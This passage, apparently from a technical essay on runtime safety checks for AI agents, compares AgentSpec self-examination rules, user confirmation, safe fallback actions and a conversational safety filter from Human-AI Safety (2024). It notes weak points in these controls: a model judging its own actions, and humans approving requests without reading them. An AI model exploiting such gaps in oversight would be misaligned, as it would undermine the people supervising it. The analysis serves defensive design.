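Some responses rely on the component being guarded. *AgentSpec* lets a rule make the agent examine its own behaviour. This may correct unintended errors, but a safety argument cannot depend on it, because the model that proposed the action also judges it. User confirmation relies on a person outside the model, but it becomes less reliable if requests come so often that the person approves them without reading.

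Refusal is usually acceptable for office software, because a payment can wait. Rules for a self-driving car or an aircraft also need a safe substitute action and a way to judge, as the decision module does, whether that action will still work in time.

A checker could apply a similar test to some changes to data, such as allowing an agent to delete a file only if a copy exists that the agent cannot reach. Restoring the copy then plays the role of the safety controller, and the files with such copies roughly correspond to the recoverable region. This approach does not work for sending a confidential message, because restoring a copy cannot undo the disclosure.

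*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending filters to conversation, where the system to keep safe includes the person. In its example, a person is about to heat food, and the filter changes the assistant's answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The filter has to predict what the person will do after reading the answer, much as Simplex predicts the next state. However, nobody has a formula for people as dependable as the one for the cart's brakes.
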